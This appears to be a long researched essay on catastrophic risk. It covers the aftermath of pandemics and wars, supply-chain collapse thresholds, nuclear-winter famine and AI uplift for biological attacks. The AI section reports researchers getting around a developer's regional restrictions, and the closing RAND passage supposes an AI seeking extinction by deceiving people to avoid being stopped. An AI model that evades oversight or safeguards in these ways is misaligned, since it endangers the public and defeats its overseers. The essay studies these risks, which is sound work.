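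Trust has been slower to return. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in late 2023, and had risen only to 76 percent a year later. Measles vaccination among American kindergartners fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. American attitudes to science were already dividing along party lines before the pandemic, so it isn't the only cause.

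Governments have both strengthened and cut back their defenses against pandemics. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, for later negotiation. In August 2025 the United States canceled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached the public fastest in 2020, and in January 2026 it left the WHO.

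COVID-19 is mostly evidence against the view that emergencies let governments keep exceptional powers. Governments closed borders, schools and workplaces on a scale unprecedented in peacetime, then gave up nearly all of these powers within three years. China, which had the strictest controls and the least need to please voters, dropped them in December 2022 after street protests. By September 2021, at least 26 US states had passed laws to reduce health officials' emergency powers, according to Kaiser Health News. COVID-19 seems to have left several countries less willing to act next time, though a deadlier pandemic might produce a different reaction.

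### What the world wars changed

The First World War killed around 20 million people and the Second between 60 and 80 million. Population recovered quickly in most places. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly 14 percent of its population, and regained its prewar total by the mid-1950s, though the 1959 census still counted almost 21 million more women than men. Poland took until the late 1970s to recover, partly because the victors had redrawn its borders and moved millions of people.

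Estimates differ somewhat on how long the world wars reduced output. Miguel and Roland cite work by A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, who found that the economic effects of both wars faded after 15 to 20 years, in capitalist and socialist countries alike. West German output per person, which had collapsed at the end of the Second World War, passed its prewar level in the mid-1950s. Barro and colleagues estimate that the First World War reduced output per person in the typical country by 8.4 percent and that about half of the loss was permanent. But their analysis follows each country for only eight years after the war deaths and stops in 1929, so a loss that took 15 to 20 years to recover would also appear permanent.

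Political changes have lasted much longer. The First World War ended the Ottoman Empire, and many of the borders that Britain and France drew in its former lands are still in use. The Second World War led to nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have and nobody has a credible plan to abolish. The European colonial empires had mostly disappeared by 1975, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193.

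The United Nations also comes close to a lock-in. In 1945 the five main victors of the war gave themselves permanent seats on the Security Council with a veto, and amending the UN Charter requires approval from all five. More than 80 years later the same five seats remain, although different governments now hold China's and Russia's. Germany and Japan, which have two of the world's largest economies, still have no permanent seat.

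### Deaths, or victory and defeat?

Who won, who was bankrupt and where each army stood in 1945 explain how much power countries had after the Second World War much better than the number of people they lost. The Soviet Union suffered the most deaths and came out controlling half of Europe. Japan, where about 4 percent of the population died, lost its empire and had its constitution replaced. Britain lost less than 1 percent of its people and won the war, but 20 years later it had given up most of its empire.

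The 1918 flu is an even better comparison, because it struck in the same years as the First World War and killed about as many people, possibly several times more. Unlike the war, it didn't move borders or bring down empires. When an enemy kills people, governments have someone to punish and can make demands at a peace conference, which usually isn't the case when a virus kills them. An AI-enabled attack would probably resemble a war in this respect even if the weapon were a disease, at least if people knew or thought they knew who was responsible.

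Deaths still mattered, because they helped decide who won. Russia's enormous losses contributed to the revolution of 1917, and armies that run out of soldiers surrender. Some of the changes might have come without either war. Independence movements were growing before the Second World War began, and physicists had already discovered nuclear fission. The wars may therefore have affected when decolonization and the bomb came more than whether they came, though, as with Sarajevo, there is no way to test this.

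The table converts each disaster into an equivalent share of today's population.

| Event | Deaths | Share of humanity at the time | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | About 20 million | 1.1 percent | 90 million |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17 to 100 million | 1 to 5.4 percent | 80 to 450 million |
| Second World War | 60 to 80 million | 2.6 to 3.5 percent | 220 to 290 million |
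| COVID-19 | 15 to 27 million | 0.2 to 0.3 percent | 15 to 30 million |

After losses of this size, populations and economies mostly recovered within a generation, but some of the political changes have lasted for a century. No disaster since 1900 has killed 10 percent of humanity. The First World War and the highest estimate for the 1918 flu together come to about 6.5 percent. Some countries, including the Soviet Union and Poland, lost more than a tenth of their people, but they rebuilt while most other countries were still functioning. Expecting an equally quick recovery from 830 million deaths, about 10 percent of people today, means assuming that food supplies, power and trade would continue despite a loss about three times as large, relative to population, as in the Second World War.

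## How many deaths modern supply systems could absorb

Most survivors of the Black Death, which killed about 40 percent of Europeans, could still grow their own food, but most people in rich countries today could not. They rely on farms that need machines, fuel and fertilizer from other suppliers, and on shops that would start to run out within days if deliveries stopped. Modern societies might therefore collapse after losing a smaller share of their people than medieval ones would have. But trade and industry also provide stocks, spare capacity and substitutes, and researchers have little data on which effect is larger.

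### How a shortage of workers could spread

A pandemic leaves power lines and water pipes intact, so it disrupts services only through the people who run them. Some workers die, and many more fall ill, look after relatives or stay home out of fear. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers who work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), describes how this could lead to a cascading failure. Households that lose water and electricity find it harder to wash or stay at home, so infections rise, more workers miss work and more services fail. People who never caught the disease could die for lack of food, clean water or medical care.

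The simplest model gives each service a minimum share of its normal staff, m. The service fails once absence exceeds 1 − m. If a share d of the staff has died and a share s of the survivors stays at home, the service keeps running as long as

(1 − d)(1 − s) ≥ m.

The table shows what share of the surviving staff could stay at home before a service failed. The 25 and 82 percent columns use the two ends of a range from Mulhall and colleagues. The 60 percent column matches the 40 percent peak absence that the US government told employers in 2006 to plan for.

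| Staff who have died | m = 25 percent | m = 60 percent | m = 82 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 75 percent | 39 percent | 17 percent |
| 10 percent | 72 percent | 33 percent | 9 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | Already failed | Already failed |

Unless a large share of the staff dies, the survivors' behavior matters more than the deaths. If a system needs 60 percent of its original staff to keep running (m = 60 percent), the margin, meaning the share of survivors who can stay home, shrinks by only six points when deaths rise from 1 to 10 percent of staff. Widespread fear could use up the whole margin with hardly any deaths.

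In the model, the death toll would also jump at the threshold. Suppose a disease kills 5 percent of humanity, or 415 million people. If services hold, that is roughly the final toll. If they fail everywhere and a fifth of the survivors then die, the toll is about 2 billion. A small increase in worker absence could therefore make the kind of event Beckstead worried about several times deadlier and recovery much more doubtful.

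Real services rarely fail all at once. A utility short of staff can postpone maintenance, close offices and serve some districts for only part of the day. Some needs also shrink with the population, since 10 percent fewer people eat about 10 percent less food. But pipes and power lines need almost as much upkeep as before, which was also the problem with Egypt's irrigation after the plague.

### Guesses about the minimum

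Mulhall and colleagues started with the 55 million Americans whom executive orders classed as essential during COVID-19, then estimated how many of them it would take to meet the country's basic needs for three months. The high estimate, 45 million, includes every essential farm and health worker and about two-fifths of the workers in several other groups. The low estimate, 14 million, assumes that restaurants and shops close and that food goes straight to homes. It includes half of the energy and telecommunications workers and a fifth of the health workers. The fraction for health workers is similar to the share who dealt directly with COVID-19, but most of the other fractions are assumptions.

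The range estimates how many jobs a society could do without, while the formula depends on how many people could be missing from the jobs that remain. Illness would remove needed and unneeded workers alike, and a shop assistant can't quickly replace an engineer. A country might therefore cope if it chose to send three-quarters of its essential workers home, but be in serious trouble if it lost a random quarter of its most specialized staff.

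Other published figures are planning assumptions. Los Angeles asked each city department how it would do its core work with 20, 35 and 50 percent of its staff absent, according to Safety+Health's *Ready, willing and able?* *Electric Companies and Pandemics* (2020) says that power companies also plan for pandemics in which they have to run with a much smaller workforce for an extended period. Neither source establishes how many absences would make a service fail. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* says societies will collapse "if too many essential workers die or refuse to work", but that is almost true by definition, and it is hard to know how many would be too many.

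The US Department of Homeland Security's modeling report, *National Population, Economic, and Infrastructure Impacts of Pandemic Influenza with Strategic Recommendations* (2007), predicted that a severe flu pandemic would strain some infrastructure, but that training and certifying critical workers well in advance could relieve most of the strain. Health care was the exception because it couldn't cope without extra facilities. The *Pandemic Comms Impact Study* (2007) predicted that working from home would succeed for most people if absence was low, suffer badly at 40 percent absence, and become unusable for most people above that. Networks were much better by 2020 and carried an enormous shift to home working, so such forecasts can go out of date quickly.

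### Absence during COVID-19 and Ebola

Worker absence in the United States stayed far below these levels during COVID-19. *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations* (Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues) found that 2.2 percent of full-time workers missed work for health reasons in April 2020, about the same as in earlier years. Among personal care workers and health care assistants, the figure was about 5 percent, roughly double the usual rate. The survey covered one week a month, could have missed local outbreaks and didn't count people who stayed at home to look after someone else.

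National averages can hide serious local trouble. The absence rate among production workers, a group that includes meatpackers, was only 3.7 percent, yet Mulhall and colleagues report that American meat processing fell by 40 percent at its worst. About a third of water utilities had staff shortages that affected their work. But total farm output fell by only 2.6 percent in 2020, and shoppers who couldn't find one food could usually buy another.

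The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 is better evidence about the effects of fear. It killed about 4,800 people in Liberia, roughly a tenth of 1 percent of the population, but Mulhall and colleagues report that rice yields fell by 12 percent nationally and by up to 25 percent in the worst-hit districts, largely because people were afraid of infection. Liberia didn't collapse, though it had a great deal of foreign help.

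Essential workers could stay home even as society broke down around them. Some skeptics find this implausible because the workers need food and water too, but one worker's shift has little effect on whether the power stays on and greatly increases that worker's own risk of infection. When the public health researcher Robyn Gershon surveyed about 1,100 essential workers in the New York area, just under half said they would be both able and willing to work in a severe pandemic, though survey answers may be a poor guide to what people would do. Gershon told Safety+Health that workers who trust their employer to protect them are significantly more likely to come in.

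Respirators would be scarce at first. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that America's vital workers would need 33 million high-grade respirators in an extreme pandemic, but the country could quickly find about 7 million, most of them in private workplaces. Both figures are very uncertain, but the ranges don't overlap. The national stockpile alone would probably be enough to protect the people who make and deliver more respirators, so the shortage might ease if services survived the first few months.

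Lockdowns would reduce infections but also keep people from working. In the models from *Resilience management during large-scale epidemic outbreaks* (2017), some containment measures did more harm than good overall because they slowed the recovery of basic services.

### Famine after a nuclear war

A supply failure could also begin with a failed harvest. A team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia produced the best-known estimates by modeling nuclear wars in which soot from burning cities rose into the upper atmosphere and dimmed the sun for years. The team used 2010 food data for countries with a combined population of 6.7 billion.

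| Soot | War | Killed directly | Left without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia's team fed the results of a climate model into models of fisheries and four major crops. Calories from those crops fell by 7 percent in the smallest war, up to 50 percent in the middle one and about 90 percent in the largest. The team assumed that stored food ran out in the first year, international trade in food stopped and people ate half of the grain now fed to animals. For each country, they calculated how many people the remaining food could support at 1,911 calories a day, and assumed that everyone else got nothing.

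The last column therefore depends heavily on politics. In the 47-million-tonne case, 2.5 billion people could be left without food, but the team found that the same harvest would feed everyone if the world shared it equally, wasted none at home and fed no crops to livestock.

The model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer and damage to infrastructure, all of which would make the famine worse. It also leaves out new crops and unconventional foods, and it doesn't subtract people who have already died from the number who need to eat. Xia acknowledges the model's many assumptions and simplifications, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. One critic thinks the estimate of 5 billion deaths is at least a hundred times too high. That would put the toll at 50 million or less, which would require a remarkably good response in almost every country.

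Physicists disagree about the soot as well. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's results with those of Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a few researchers have done most of the studies, many of them use the same model data, and the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain.

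In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, a National Academies committee found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It is greatest for the fires and their smoke, and for food supplies and human behavior. The largest war the committee proposed as a baseline for future models uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's largest. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee urged researchers when presenting its work to study the range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases. But the committee did no modeling of its own, so it offers no lower death toll to replace Xia's.

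In Xia's scenarios, famine threatens 9 to 18 times as many people as the bombs kill. That ratio doesn't apply to a pandemic, which wouldn't block sunlight, but it suggests that the direct death toll can be a very poor measure of an event's size.

### Food without sunlight or industry

ALLFED's co-founder David Denkenberger believes that everyone alive could be fed through a nuclear winter. In interviews with 80,000 Hours, he discusses farming seaweed and converting paper mills to turn plant fiber into edible sugar. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found that combinations of such foods could meet most nutritional needs, though with some vitamin deficiencies. In ALLFED's early modeling of the 150-million-tonne case without trade, ending livestock and biofuel production, cutting waste and rationing stored food by themselves roughly tripled the calories available.

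These plans depend on an effective response. A converted paper mill needs electricity, spare parts and a government that sets the right priorities. The nutrition study lists damage to industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties. The foods might save billions of lives if sunlight fell while the economy still worked, but far fewer if the war had also destroyed the factories. ALLFED has begun to study the loss of sunlight and industry together.

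Losing industry alone would be less severe for harvests. Mulhall and colleagues cite an estimate that, without industrial farming, yields of major crops would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, not counting any labor shortage, and by 35 to 48 percent once stocks of fuel, fertilizer and pesticide run out. In 2010 the world had 2,855 calories of food per person per day, so supply could fall by a third before the average reached Xia's minimum of 1,911, if nobody wasted food and everyone got an equal share. Diverting animal feed to people would add to the margin. Getting food into cities without fuel would be the harder problem. Mulhall and colleagues warn that a year without industry could cause famine even in the United States.

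### Stocks, rationing and islands

World grain stocks equal roughly three to four months of normal use, although China holds about half of them. Governments have rationed scarce supplies many times, from gasoline in the Second World War to electricity in California in 2000 and 2001. Ukraine has used constant repairs and scheduled blackouts to keep its power system running through years of Russian strikes, though it has also relied on imported equipment and electricity. Most people do work that a society could suspend for a few months, so some of them could help with the work that can't stop.

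*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a society can keep its equipment and expertise but lose the organization required to send them where they are needed. Backups that look separate may also rely on the same communications and fail together, just as global cooling would hit all of Rodriguez's scattered groups of survivors at once.

A catastrophe would also affect some countries much less than others. New Zealand largely kept COVID-19 out until most adults had been vaccinated. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries and judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most likely to cope with a loss of sunlight. Xia's team found that Australia could feed itself even after the largest war they modeled, mainly because its wheat would do comparatively well, though they expected many refugees to arrive there.

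Even a good refuge would need preparation. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* assumes that New Zealand loses all its trade. At current production levels, its frost-resistant crops would fall 26 percent short of feeding the population after a war with no nuclear winter, and 71 percent short after one with a severe nuclear winter. The dairy and meat that the country now exports could fill the gap if farms could keep running without imported fuel and machinery. Australia and New Zealand could avoid collapse and still be unable to make many of the medicines, chips and machines they now buy, because they have only about 33 million people between them.

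### Luke Kemp's argument

The risk researcher Luke Kemp argues in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that a modern collapse would be worse than ancient ones. He draws on 324 cases, from Bronze Age empires to Somalia, according to The Irish Times (2025). In an interview with the Guardian, *'Self-termination is most likely'*, he gives three reasons. First, elites fight to keep control when a society collapses, and they now have nuclear weapons. Second, people could once go back to farming or foraging, but most are now specialists who depend on global infrastructure. Third, today's threats are far worse than past ones.

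The second reason has some support from history. Kemp argues that ordinary people were often better off after an empire fell, because they escaped taxes, war and slavery. *The people's history of collapse*, a sympathetic review, notes that people became taller and healthier after the Bronze Age collapses. But much of the Roman population suffered when Rome fell, because it had come to depend on a large market for specialized goods. The empires of the late Bronze Age relied on one another for food and tin, and most fell once that trade broke down. A much larger share of humanity now depends on such trade, although subsistence farmers depend on it less.

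Kemp's cases are weaker evidence about deaths. Ikenberry's Foreign Affairs review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), lists the causes of collapse that Kemp identifies as overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership. These explain why states collapse, but not how many workers a supply system can lose. Kemp's publisher, Penguin, describes the next collapse as likely to be "global, swift and irreversible", of which "irreversible" is the hardest to justify. A reviewer for Peace Magazine replies that Roman buildings and literature still influence the world long after the empire disappeared. That is a fair point about culture, but it doesn't show that a city could still get food after a collapse.

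Kemp is probably right that losing a given share of the population would now be more dangerous for most city dwellers than it was in 1347, but that doesn't mean the threshold is low. Even with m at 82 percent, deaths alone would have to remove 18 percent of workers before services failed, which is about 1.5 billion people if everyone were equally likely to die. Hundreds of millions of deaths could cause a worldwide collapse only if fear, illness or a loss of coordination kept many more people from working, in most countries at once and for long enough to exhaust their stocks. That didn't happen with COVID-19 or Ebola, but neither disease was both very deadly and very widespread.

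### Measurements that would help

Better estimates of m would probably reduce the uncertainty most. Utilities and food companies could run drills in which a randomly chosen third or half of their staff stayed away, and measure how long they could keep operating. Researchers could use COVID-19 records to check how output changed as absence rose at particular workplaces, and whether workers who had said in surveys that they would come in did so.

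For nuclear winter, the National Academies want several teams to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do. Full-scale trials of resilient foods would show how quickly a factory could switch to making them, and possible refuges could list their essential imports. For now, even specialists rely heavily on opinion. To estimate how far a total loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential, researchers polled the audience at an effective altruism conference in 2018.

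## How deadly an AI-enabled attack could be

AI could make an attack more likely, by helping more people carry one out, and could also make it larger. Most experiments so far have measured how much AI helps people carry out an attack. The three views on permanent change depend at least as much on an attack's size as on its likelihood, because small attacks could become ten times as common without any of them killing 1 percent of humanity.

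In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses a simple model of a lone attacker, or a very small group, who tries to start an epidemic. He estimates how many people have the ability, how many of them would try in a given year and how often the disease would spread. He uses these estimates to calculate the yearly chance of an epidemic, then multiplies it by a death toll of about 2.5 million, with a 90 percent range of 100,000 to 10 million.

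In the model's main scenario, future AI systems teach laboratory skills and help with planning, and nobody adds new safeguards. The number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The death toll per epidemic stays the same, and the top of its range, 10 million deaths, is 0.12 percent of humanity. Expected deaths rise further, from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, if AI also helps attackers find more dangerous pathogens. The model leaves out attacks by states.

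### Trials with novices

Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from an AI system "uplift", and on written and computer tasks it is already large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience hard problems relevant to biosecurity. Some could use several leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from 2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

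Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefense experts scored the plans much higher when the writers had Claude 4 models without safeguards than when they had only the internet. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, found no significant difference.

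*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do real laboratory work, run by the nonprofit Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal experience attempted tasks that together resemble the process of recreating a virus. They worked with a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

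That result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users lost confidence in the models as the weeks passed.

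A team from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, an American research institute, later checked the participants' notebooks and conversations. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Christopher Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing a planning step that needed only a computer, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the task. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, so the weak result from 2025 is poor reassurance about current systems.

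### Laboratory skill and materials

Many skeptics think a lack of information was never the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied state and terrorist weapons programs for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and concluded that tacit knowledge and good organization mattered more than access to instructions or materials. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The tasks in the trial were also simpler than a complete project.

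In December 2025, RAND published the opposite assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged their guidance accurate. They also cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb as evidence that a determined person can do difficult technical work without the usual training. But explosives are a different problem from viruses, and a novice needs more than accurate instructions. Hong and colleagues tested what novices could do with AI help, which bears more directly on the risk.

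How much tacit knowledge matters also depends on the task. In an eight-person pilot at Anthropic in 2024, AI made no difference because everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The 2025 trial partly supports both sides, because novices did better than expected at growing cells, which people had thought would require a mentor, but worse than expected at most other tasks.

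Trained scientists raise a different concern because they already have the skills and laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support either medicine or biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses, and two involved toxins or venoms, which can't spread from person to person. Several of the researchers had links to state programs, and all five cases involved getting around the company's regional restrictions.

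The help ranged from editing and data analysis to drafting a complete grant application in about an hour. In one case the safeguards blocked the most sensitive requests, and in another they confined the researcher to weak models. In the two toxin cases they mostly let the work continue, because the same research could lead to new drugs. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases are good evidence that capable laboratories want to use these models, but they don't show how much faster the work went or that any of it would produce a weapon.

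### What past attacks and pandemics have killed

Terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo spent years in the 1990s trying to make them but killed nobody with them, though its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. States and accidents have done more damage, and natural diseases have done far more.

| Event | Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
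| Oregon food poisoning, 1984 | Religious group; 751 people fell ill | None |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Probably one scientist | 5 |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | Accident at a Soviet military site | At least 66 |
| Biological warfare in China, 1930s and 1940s | Japanese army | Tens to hundreds of thousands, disputed |
| Influenza, 1977 | Probably a laboratory or vaccine trial | About 700,000 |
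| Influenza, 1957 and 1968 | Natural | 1 to 4 million each |
| COVID-19 | Disputed | 15 to 27 million |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | Natural | 17 to 100 million |
| HIV/AIDS, since about 1980 | Natural | More than 40 million |

The 1977 influenza is the most relevant case for forecasters. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists suspect that people reintroduced it by accident. If so, humans have caused at least one epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in the 81 years since 1945, a rate of about 1.2 percent a year. COVID-19 would be a second if it came from a laboratory. One or two accidents would be very little evidence about deliberate attacks, but they would show that humans can cause epidemics of this size without AI.

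### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The table gives the experts' median estimates.

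| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. They include keeping the most capable models' weights private, so that nobody could download a model and remove its protections.

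Most experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute surveyed another 77 people after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3 percent, although their question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The o3 result therefore doesn't establish that the risk is 1.5 percent. Doing well on the test may be a weaker sign of danger than the first panel assumed, or the second panel may have been less worried.

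The second panel also predicted the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the people with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5 percent did. Virologists were the least accurate group and superforecasters the most. After learning the results, the people who answered the follow-up survey lowered their median forecast of an outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, they would put the risk at 0.7 percent. The forecasters disagreed widely. In the original survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

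Forecasters give smaller events much higher probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Respondents thought infrastructure errors and cyberattacks were the most likely causes, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower.

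Terrorist groups already use AI, mostly for familiar purposes. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has built it into combat and daily operations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI's likely effect on terrorism as "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and ranks propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

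Juelich also worked on the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which appeared in October 2026. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine predictions about how the first one may occur. The researchers worded the predictions so that events could prove them wrong, which makes them easier to check than a probability for the year 2100. But they are more useful for estimating the chance of a first attack than the size of later ones.

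### How often a large epidemic becomes an enormous one

An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 83,000. One percent of humanity is 83 million people, or 830 times as many. The forecasts therefore need to be combined with an estimate of how many epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people would kill at least 83 million.

For many kinds of disaster, the chance of exceeding a given size falls roughly as a power of that size. If an event has already killed more than x₀ people, the chance that it kills more than x is

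(x / x₀)^(−a).

The exponent a describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A small a means a heavy tail, where very large events are uncommon but not negligible. If x₀ is 100,000 deaths and x is 83 million, the chance that an event that kills at least x₀ people kills at least x is 830^(−0.5), or 3.5 percent, when a is 0.5, and 1 in 830, or 0.12 percent, when a is 1.

| Deaths | a = 0.5 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.7 | a = 1 |
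|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 million (1 percent of humanity) | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.12% |
| 830 million (10 percent) | 1.1% | 0.45% | 0.18% | 0.012% |
| 4.15 billion (50 percent) | 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.06% | 0.002% |

Published estimates for epidemics lie between the outer columns. *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) reports a value of about 0.6, based on 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.71 for epidemics since 1600, but it measures deaths per year as a share of the world's population instead of total deaths. Both estimates depend on old death tolls that may be badly wrong, as the dispute over the Justinianic Plague shows. Many of the epidemics also occurred before vaccines, antibiotics or clean water.

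A heavy tail makes the average death toll much higher than the typical one. If a is 0.5, half of the epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people kill fewer than 400,000, but the average toll is about 57 million, even with tolls capped at the world's population. If a is 1, the average is only 1.2 million.

The estimate can depend more on the value of a than on the effect of AI. Suppose the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 1.5 percent, the higher of the experts' conditional forecasts. The yearly chance of one that kills at least 1 percent of humanity is then about 1 in 1,900 if a is 0.5, and 1 in 55,000 if a is 1. That is a 29-fold difference, while the forecast increase from AI, from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, is fivefold. The published values of a, 0.6 and 0.7, give a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 7,000.

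Engineered epidemics might not follow the same size pattern as natural ones. Evolution favors diseases that spread, and killing the host quickly often limits their spread. A designer could aim for both spread and lethality, and could try to defeat the medical response, so a larger share of engineered epidemics might be enormous. But most attackers would probably copy a known disease, for which doctors may have vaccines or drugs, and many would do it badly. If AI mainly helps novices, it might add many small and medium-sized epidemics and a few enormous ones, so the share that become enormous would fall even as their number rose. AI help for skilled state laboratories would be more worrying, because it would be more likely to lead to enormous epidemics. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that experts have so far seen steady refinement in AI tools for designing proteins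 and genomes, but no fundamental change.

Forecasters seem to expect a heavier tail than history suggests. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median chance of 0.8 percent that engineered pathogens would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.01 percent a year, or roughly 3 percent of the 0.3 percent yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The published values of a would put that share between 0.18 and 0.45 percent. The comparison is loose because different people answered different questions, and the superforecasters may expect the danger to grow later in the century.

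Superforecasters and biorisk experts in the same tournament also disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens. Superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 0.8 percent and extinction at 0.01 percent. Biorisk experts gave 3 percent and 1 percent, which implies that about a third of such catastrophes would kill everyone. That is hard to reconcile with Luisa Rodriguez's work on scattered survivors. Data on past epidemics can't settle the disagreement, because none came close to causing extinction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) calls the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem" and proposes that analysts develop detailed scenarios before they assign probabilities.

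### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined whether a very capable AI system could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or geoengineering. They found that all three would be extremely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over almost all of the planet's land.

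Nuclear war looked unlikely to cause human extinction, since even a full exchange between today's arsenals would probably leave survivors. A pathogen was more plausible, but even one that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave survivors whom an AI system would have to find and kill. Deliberately heating the planet would require industrial production on a scale that would be hard to hide. Any route would also require the system to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and deceive or persuade people for long enough to avoid being stopped.

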